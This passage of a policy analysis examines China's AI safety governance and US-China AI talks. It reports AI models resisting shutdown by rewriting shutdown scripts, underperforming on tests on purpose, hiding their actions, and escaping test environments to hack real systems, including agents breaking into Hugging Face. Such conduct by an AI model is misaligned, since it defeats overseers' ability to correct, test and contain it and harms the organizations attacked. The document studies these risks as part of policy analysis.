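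TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) addresses loss of control much more directly than Chen's six headings do. One of its five governing principles is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control. The preface describes signs that AI is starting to improve itself, and says people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can predict and control. The framework also calls for shared international principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

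They sort risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data or computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI. Secondary risks come from AI's wider effects on society, and include AI escaping human control. Developers and officials are supposed to grade each risk by where the system operates, how intelligent it is and how many people use it.

TC260 describes models that behaved in ways nobody intended. Some rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in order to keep working. Others recognized a test and then did worse on purpose or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes part of the problem to poor alignment during training, which leaves a model without a reliable grasp of the safety rules. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies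 questioned whether Xi had alignment in mind when he spoke of loss of control. TC260's account helps answer her doubt by showing that the experts who draft Chinese guidance have alignment in mind, even if the leaders do not.

Yet TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and wants regulators to tolerate mistakes by testing new products in controlled settings. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, a complaint Chen shares. The document offers guidance to developers and users, so a company doesn't break the law by ignoring its passages on deception.

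### Influence or borrowed language?

Following particular phrases from one text to another gives some idea of who influences whom.

| Date | Text | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from Xue's committee | AI should always remain under human control |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's Paris document | Early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks |
| April 2025 | Summary of the Politburo session | Technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
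| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Growing concern about loss of control |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | "Loss of control", AI always under human control, and the April 2025 list with laws added |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Xi's sentences almost word for word, with technical detail on deception and self-improvement |

Some of the language seems to have passed from experts to leaders. An expert committee called for constant human control five years before Xi's speech, and technical drafters were writing about loss of control about ten months before his first known use of the phrase for AI specifically. Other language clearly came from Xi. Framework 3.0 calls for laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response, which matches the passage from his speech that Xinhua's commentary quotes. Once a Chinese leader has used a phrase, officials repeat it widely, so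 later uses are not independent evidence that anyone is worried.

The order of the texts doesn't prove that the scientists caused the change either. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, offers a simpler explanation. When Chinese models lagged behind, officials considered the dangers of the most capable models distant. Now that Chinese companies are close to the frontier, those dangers are China's problem too. She adds that a country seeking to lead on AI governance has to show that it shares other countries' concerns.

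Accidents abroad may also have influenced Beijing more than any adviser has. In August 2026, the People's Daily commentary *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, which compares AI to a very fast horse, discussed the OpenAI models that had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. It used the Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, and argued that governance had not kept up. It also drew a conclusion that suits Chinese industry, since engineers at the hacked company had investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, after the safeguards on several closed models got in the way.

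Haas's theory is consistent with all of this, because leaders turn to experts when a shock occurs. But it means the scientists' influence may consist mostly of having an explanation ready when something goes wrong.

Framework 3.0 explains, in Chinese and to Chinese developers, how a model might fake a poor test result. Someone with expertise and a say in the drafting thought this was important. A government that wanted only to sound responsible abroad could have stopped at a sentence about human control, so this level of technical detail is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing is merely copying foreign vocabulary.

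The contrast between control and speed may also be too sharp. Officials who want control over information have their own reasons to fear a system that nobody controls. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Chinese regulators have shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Arcesati points to an essay in the Party's leading theory journal in which human control seemed to include preserving people's own judgment and power, which is broader than keeping a model from escaping but doesn't exclude it.

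SCSP's claims about priorities are better supported. China's "AI Plus" program aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The latest Five-Year Plan makes using AI a central goal, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Someone with that view can support every safety passage in the framework without wanting to slow AI development.

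The scientists have probably influenced which dangers officials recognize, but not how much officials will give up to avoid them. Singer and colleagues similarly describe the people around CnAISDA as influential but in a minority in a policy world focused on development.

### What would show real influence

The best evidence that the scientists' concerns had become a priority would be a decision by regulators that required a sacrifice, such as holding back a leading Chinese model because it deceived its testers, even though it had passed every check on political content. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in July that Xi's speech would lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. The companies that became more cautious in the autumn may have been responding to such pressure, but no outsider has shown that regulators ordered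 the change.

A mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents could provide evidence sooner. People's Daily reports that the authorities have "handed down" (下达) the standard, which normally means they have commissioned it, not that it has taken effect. If the final text requires developers to test whether an agent resists being shut down or behaves differently when watched, ideas from the voluntary framework will have become law. If it covers only passwords, permissions and data leaks, the security agencies' concerns will have prevailed.

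It also matters whether the rules cover unreleased models. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI applies to services for the public and exempts systems that companies only develop or use internally, which makes sense if the main worry is what citizens read. People who fear loss of control worry at least as much about what happens inside the lab, where OpenAI's models began their escape. A requirement to report such incidents, or to let inspectors test unreleased models, would be hard to explain as censorship.

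If Beijing gave CnAISDA or one of its members permanent staff, money and the legal power to examine companies' models, that would also be evidence of the scientists' influence. It would put them in the kind of position that Haas found so important in the Mediterranean. More speeches about human control would be much weaker evidence, because officials can now repeat Xi's words whether or not they share the concern.

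## What have talks between the two sides produced?

Leading scientists from China and the West agreed in 2024 on several things AI systems should never do. Their governments have agreed on much less. They have affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, set up an AI dialogue, and promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In November 2026 the American side also reported an understanding on military AI. None of these official agreements limits what a company may build, and neither government supported a September 2026 proposal to slow AI development worldwide.

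### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Two of the four conveners, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, came from Tsinghua. The other two were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known result. The signers included all four conveners, Geoffrey Hinton, and Xue Lan, the policy scholar who advises China's cabinet. They agreed on five red lines:

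- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

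Enforcing the other lines depends on the fifth, because regulators would mostly check a model by testing it, and those tests are worthless if the model can hide its abilities.

Some of the lines are stricter than they look because they cover what a system can do as well as what it does. A model that could run a damaging cyberattack but always refuses would still cross the fourth line. Agreeing to this was easier in March 2024, when models were much worse at hacking. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether that crossed the line depends on how much damage counts as "serious", and the scientists did not create a body to decide.

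Later meetings dealt more with how to enforce such limits. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for agreements on emergency preparedness, so that national authorities could coordinate if an AI system caused a catastrophe. They also wanted developers to show that their models were safe, and wanted more research on how countries could verify each other's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Hinton asked developers to assess their models before release and called for red lines that outsiders could check.

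The idea of red lines has spread in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built its risk framework around them, and China's AI safety association called for scientific agreement on them in a document it presented in Paris. But the red lines came from Track 2 (unofficial) talks, so they bound neither government.

### Geneva, May 2024

Two months after the Beijing meeting, officials from the two governments held their first talks on AI, in Geneva. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, which draws on four people who attended, reports that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates treated the American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

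The two governments described the talks more positively. Washington called them "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Diplomats often use such language for meetings that achieve little, and this one ended without a joint statement or a common project. The attendees' account appeared two years later and mostly reflects American disappointment, but the Chinese summary supports part of that account because it mentions strong objections to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

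The choice of delegates explains much of the talks' outcome. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies.

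The Americans had therefore prepared to meet people like Yao and Xue, but they talked mainly to diplomats. Several of China's most eminent scientists had signed a statement about the danger of runaway AI two months earlier, so the delegates' remarks about it are poor evidence of what Chinese researchers thought. The remarks are better evidence that the scientists' agreement had not yet changed the government's negotiating position.

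Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was ever as unaware of these risks as it seemed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. Sullivan thinks Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, understood that the technology required some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

### What the nuclear statement covers

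Biden and Xi reached their first agreement on AI in November 2024, when they met in Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

The leaders' statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could let AI analyze radar signals and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a person gave the order. Some accounts exaggerate the agreement. *Fears of an AI breakthrough*, for example, describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the networks that carry orders, and the software that helps officers compare options.

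A person could still order a strike because of a false warning from an AI system, a danger some Chinese military writers have raised. The statement did not provide for inspections or exchanges of technical information, so each side has to take the other's word.

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but that it wasn't interested. For more than a year, Washington and Beijing argued mainly about chips.

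### Why the talks resumed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to it. Officials said alarm about the model in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that month that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

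Singer also argued that the extreme risks were no longer only an American concern, citing Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for them. Jack Clark of Anthropic had said the laboratory's results resembled his company's. Singer wanted the governments to begin by discussing how to test models, including how to organize "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Under his proposal, the two sides would not share the prompts they use to draw out sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also thought Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety promises.

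On May 19, after Trump had returned home, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to introduce them while the two countries were competing. He added that "we want to have some guardrails."

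Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two governments would work out a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. This goal was narrower than the one the Americans took to Geneva. It also required less of China, because a government can want to keep hackers away from AI without believing that AI might escape human control.

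In July, Reuters reported that the US and China would hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

### The September meeting in New York

On September 20 Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's economic policy. Bessent told reporters afterward that the AI dialogue now existed. The United States had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

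A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry described the event a little differently, saying that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their regular trade talks (*商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Securities Times, 2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, so "first" seems to mean the first in this new series.

In 2024, diplomats and national security staff were in charge. Now the two lead negotiators were economic officials who already met regularly to discuss tariffs. This helps because they know each other and can reach their leaders quickly. But it also means AI safety is negotiated alongside soybeans, rare earths and chip controls, and either side can use it to bargain. Accounts of the New York meeting don't mention any scientists taking part.

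This time, Bessent raised loss of control. He told CNBC he wanted protocols so that both sides would agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which made the danger much harder to dismiss as theoretical than it had been at the Geneva talks.

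### Comparing the two official texts

After Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, each government published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents that list beside the English version of China's list, from its State Council. *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, gives the Chinese wording.

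| Subject | White House | State Council, in English | CCTV, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" | 同意建立 (agreed to establish) |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 (China-US AI dialogue) |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月 (this November) |
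| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | 人工智能事件 (AI incidents) |

The two sides' accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese texts don't use the term, and neither does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), though Chinese negotiators may have accepted it in private.

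The American name can also mislead. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial", so a dialogue on "SI" could cover only today's chatbots and hacking tools. When Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, they meant the word in its usual, much narrower sense.

The verbs also differ, so that in the American version the dialogue already existed, while in the Chinese one the two sides had agreed to create it. Both versions refer to the "next" meeting, which makes sense if the New York session was the first. But on October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to a Beijing Daily report carried by the news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

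The two texts are almost the same in substance. Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which commits neither side to reaching a decision. Officials' comments over the following days differed on what the dialogue might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On September 28 China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking with the United States, but that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

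### How would an incident channel work?

Both governments promised a channel for AI incidents, but neither government's text defines an incident. Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear what kind of notice each side would give the other. Bessent later said that each country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

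Suppose AI agents from an American company escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank. The company would have to notice and tell the US government. An official in Washington would have to decide the incident was serious enough to report, and then reach someone in Beijing with the authority to act. That person would have to believe that the US government had not ordered the attack. If any of these steps took too long, China might already have retaliated.

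Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, thinks the channel could help with this kind of misunderstanding. He told Lim and Kok that it would need designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. He doesn't think the two sides have to trust each other first, only recognize that they share some vulnerabilities. CISS has discussed AI terminology with Brookings for years, and that work could help if officials ever define an incident.

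Similar channels have a less encouraging history. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In a crisis, officials may leave a phone line unanswered until their leaders have decided what to say.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers the channel an achievable way to build confidence but questions whether the two sides would use it effectively. He also notes that it leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face attack began inside a company's own systems, and a government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. A company might also hesitate to report an accident if the report would reveal a weakness in its best model to a foreign rival.

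In a separate commitment at the Washington summit, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, as Wu reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The published summary doesn't mention AI in connection with the memorandum. But if an autonomous drone collided with a ship in the South China Sea, a working military line could be at least as useful as the AI channel.

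### The proposal to slow down worldwide

On September 12, eight days before the New York meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers worldwide to slow their work on frontier AI so that safety measures could catch up with the capabilities of new models. Lim and Kok quote him as also writing that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world.

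SCSP reported that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Amodei's remark about a Chinese lead helps explain why. A joint slowdown would keep the leading companies, most of which are American, ahead. From Beijing's point of view, the head of one of those companies was asking Chinese developers to accept second place while describing their success as a danger. Lim and Kok write that China says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

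Amodei could answer that a dangerous model threatens China wherever someone builds it, so China would also benefit from more time. Some Chinese scientists would probably agree, since Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have supported a ban on superintelligence, which goes further than a slowdown. The ministry's reply therefore doesn't represent all Chinese researchers.

The American government didn't support a coordinated slowdown either. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), and said during Xi's visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that laboratories were free to slow down whenever they liked. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't,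 which is the reason for proposing a coordinated slowdown.

The two governments had opposite fears about the same proposal. Beijing worried that a slowdown would preserve the American lead, while Trump worried that new limits would give it away. They can't both be right about who would gain from the same rule, but a badly designed or poorly enforced rule could hurt either side.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

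Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, a week before Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year. He said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, much as Singer had recommended in May. He said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests that it was not yet working.

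Trump and Xi met on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi also urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

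The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He considered this one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement because it also covers conventional weapons.

What the agreement requires depends on which of Bessent's descriptions is accurate. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first description might require a person to take part whenever a drone chooses a target. Under the other two, a general could order an invasion and then let thousands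 of drones choose targets on their own.

"Involved" is also a weak requirement. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but that falls well short of the "sufficient, effective and responsible" control that Zeng Yi requested at the United Nations.

Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, so his words are one side's summary, not a negotiated text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work in practice. The PLA already promises that commanders will have the final say, and an agreement this vague may not require either military to change anything.

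It is also unclear whether the dialogue held a proper session in November. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. But news reports of the summit describe the leaders' exchange and Bessent's interview without mentioning a separate session, a list of delegates or any scientists. Officials may have compared testing methods and kept the results private, or the only "exchange" that month may have been the conversation between Trump and Xi.

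The two countries continued to compete during the talks. That week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centers. In the interview about the military agreement, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

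## Do researchers' ties and worries make an agreement more likely?

Contacts between scientists make a US-China agreement easier to design, but there is little evidence that they make either government want one. Researchers who know each other can work out what counts as an AI incident or how to test a dangerous model. Limits on what companies may build would require both governments to give up something they value, and most of the Chinese researchers with the closest American ties are not able to influence the Chinese government's position.

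### The argument in five steps

The hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. Many leading Chinese researchers have ties to the United States.
2. Those ties give scientists in the two countries shared concepts and some trust.
3. The researchers worry about dangerous AI.
4. They influence their governments.
5. The governments then find an agreement that serves both of them and that each can check.

As an illustration, if each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all five would hold about 17 percent of the time. An argument can sound reasonable at every step and still be unlikely overall. There are also other routes to an agreement. Economic officials negotiated the 2026 incident channel, and alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have prompted them more than any scientist did.

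Researchers with strong American ties have mostly stayed in America, while most leading researchers in China have never studied in America. This weakens the argument that researchers' ties make an agreement more likely, because it works only if the same people have both American experience and access to Chinese officials. A Google engineer from Nanjing may have dozens of American friends, but nobody in the Chinese government is likely to ask for that engineer's views on AI policy.

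A few people do have both, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Zeng Yi has no American degree, but he has worked with Western scientists on joint statements and reports. The connection between foreign scientists and Beijing therefore depends on a small group who attend the same meetings, and the thousands of Chinese researchers working in California add little to it.

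Chinese researchers who stayed in America make up about a third of the leading AI researchers there, so they could try to influence Washington. But visa worries and suspicion about their loyalty give some of them a reason to let others argue for a deal with China.

It is easier to show that American and Chinese researchers share concepts than that they trust each other. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as policy cooperation broke down. One example it gives is the glossary of AI terms from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Companies have also joined some of these discussions. An Alibaba researcher took part in Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast about shared terminology and unofficial talks. But people who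 agree on definitions may still keep secrets from each other. For example, Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report that the news site Semafor cited in May.

Worry among researchers in China would make an agreement more likely only if they feared a danger that an agreement could reduce, and feared it enough to accept a sacrifice such as delaying a model. The scientists who signed the call for a ban on superintelligence presumably meet both conditions. Nobody knows whether the rest do, because there is no good survey of their views.

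To help bring about an agreement, researchers have to influence both the Chinese and American governments. Chinese scientists have helped officials recognize certain dangers but have had much less effect on what officials will give up to avoid them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that by late September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, favored slower development, and that Trump rejected the idea. Since the people who run the leading companies couldn't persuade him, professors with ties to China probably can't either.

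Accidents may be bringing the governments' interests closer together. The German Marshall Fund lists several from the summer of 2026 besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations in July, and models from Google and Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Moonshot is Chinese, so runaway AI is no longer only an American problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks led to quick and deep cooperation, even between rivals, but adds that states might still cooperate only if they could check each other's compliance.

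### What supporters and critics of talks expect

People who expect cooperation argue that a stolen or runaway model endangers both countries, whichever one built it. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Zhou Bo of Tsinghua's CISS says in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that AI's possible harms are less clear than its benefits, and that this uncertainty increases fear and makes dialogue more important. He would like the two countries to develop common rules if they can.

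Some Americans agree. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress wanted the two countries to use the September talks to consider slower development. But Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in an Associated Press story that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give others political room to work on those risks.

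None of this requires much trust, which is its main strength. But Cui and Zhou are at institutions close to the Chinese government. Their remarks are good evidence that Beijing welcomes talks, but weaker evidence that it would accept a limit on Chinese companies.

Critics in the US and China each think the other side would gain from talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. In China, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, considers this Beijing's biggest concern.

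An American critic could add that an agreement would in practice bind only the United States. If an American company broke the rules, its employees could talk to reporters and opponents could sue, whereas a Chinese company might break them quietly, perhaps with official approval. The United States might also not need a deal. Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that cooperation may be unnecessary in the short term if strong chip controls and security preserve America's lead.

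That lead has shrunk, though. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) cites an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models scored about 3 percent below their American rivals on benchmarks, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what models can do, but a policy that depends on staying far ahead now looks riskier.

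Choosing topics carefully can reduce the risk of leaks. A brief from IAPS, an AI policy institute, lists topics that scientists can discuss without spreading dangerous abilities or revealing how advanced their country's models are, such as lessons from testing models before release. The United States would also learn from the talks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, supports them because they give Washington "visibility into where China is going". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as adding that Americans who stay away can't understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That remark would alarm a Chinese official who already suspects that the talks are a trap.

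In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using pressure to get a much bigger agreement, one that would slow frontier development. They argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual deal. Such a threat might get Beijing to negotiate, but it would also support the claim that AI safety is a cover for containment.

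A third group wants narrow technical work. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that experts exchange good practices without negotiating anything, and that export controls, open-source policy and access to American models stay off the agenda. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan told a Brookings audience in October that the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation". He suggested that technical experts discuss how to build test environments that models can't escape, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not a suitable framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

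According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former negotiators are cautious about an agreement, while many people in AI safety are hopeful. One AI safety proposal, Plan A, envisions agreements to declare computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

Over the past two years, both governments have accepted only modest commitments, which favors the narrow approach. That approach also makes the best use of the researchers' ties, because people who have tested similar models can learn from each other quickly. But better testing methods mainly help developers who already want to be careful, and they don't stop a company from skipping the tests to release its model first.

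### What the Pugwash meetings achieved

In 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash conferences. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares these conferences with the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

Pugwash's best-known contribution was the "black box", a sealed container of instruments that could monitor seismic activity remotely and so help detect underground nuclear tests. American and Soviet scientists developed it at a 1962 meeting. British Pugwash (2025) says this meeting and the talks that followed influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the treaty banned every kind of test except underground ones, which the boxes were meant to detect. The governments banned the tests they could already monitor from a distance, such as atmospheric tests, which spread radioactive debris across borders. They left out underground tests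 because monitoring those would have required equipment or inspectors on each other's territory.

Pugwash may have mattered more for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. American scientists argued at the meetings that missile defenses would push the other side to build more missiles, an idea that Soviet leaders at first rejected. The scientists helped change how a government understood its own interests, and the hopeful argument depends on Chinese AI researchers doing the same.

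It is hard to establish how much credit Pugwash deserves. In a 1972 document quoted by ICTP, a physics center in Italy, the Soviet participant Mikhail Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he believed had resulted from Pugwash proposals. He belonged to the movement, so he may have been generous. An encyclopedia entry, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, cites a literature review that found relatively strong evidence that the meetings played a key role in the 1963 and 1972 treaties. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, explains that Pugwash's influence is difficult to study because its meetings were private and its organization was complicated. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many other groups were also pressing for arms control.

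Public pressure helped the scientists. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, and fallout from such tests frightened people around the world. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a test ban, and about 11,000 scientists signed it within months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. The physicist von Hippel concludes in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. Fear among leaders probably mattered too, since the Cuban Missile Crisis came less than a year before the 1963 treaty.

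Like Chinese scientists today, Soviet scientists couldn't campaign freely in public and depended on access to their leaders. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and his first nuclear arms control initiative was to stop Soviet underground tests that August. The United States did not join him. No Chinese AI scientist is known to be that close to Xi, and even if one were, an agreement would also need the American president's consent.

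AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make an agreement harder. The leading models belong to companies that make money from them, whereas the bombs belonged to governments. Training a dangerous model is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because from outside a data center it looks much like other computing. The 1963 treaty let both countries keep their arsenals and continue testing underground, whereas a limit on AI capabilities would restrict the technology itself.

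Early Pugwash meetings were also among the few chances for Soviet and American scientists to discuss nuclear policy. Today's AI researchers read each other's papers, and Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk, so one more meeting probably adds less than it did in 1957. On the other hand, AI researchers can examine each other's open models directly, while Soviet physicists could not examine American warheads.

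### Four possible agreements

Each possible agreement would need different help from scientists and would cost the two countries different things.

| Agreement | Scientists' task | How to check compliance | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of incidents | Define incidents and explain what a model did | Compare alerts with what victims discover | Secrecy about its accidents |
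| Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Set danger thresholds and test models | Test open models, audit security for closed ones | Some open releases, which matter more to China |
| Limits on military AI | Define meaningful human control | Very difficult without access to weapons and command systems | Speed in combat |
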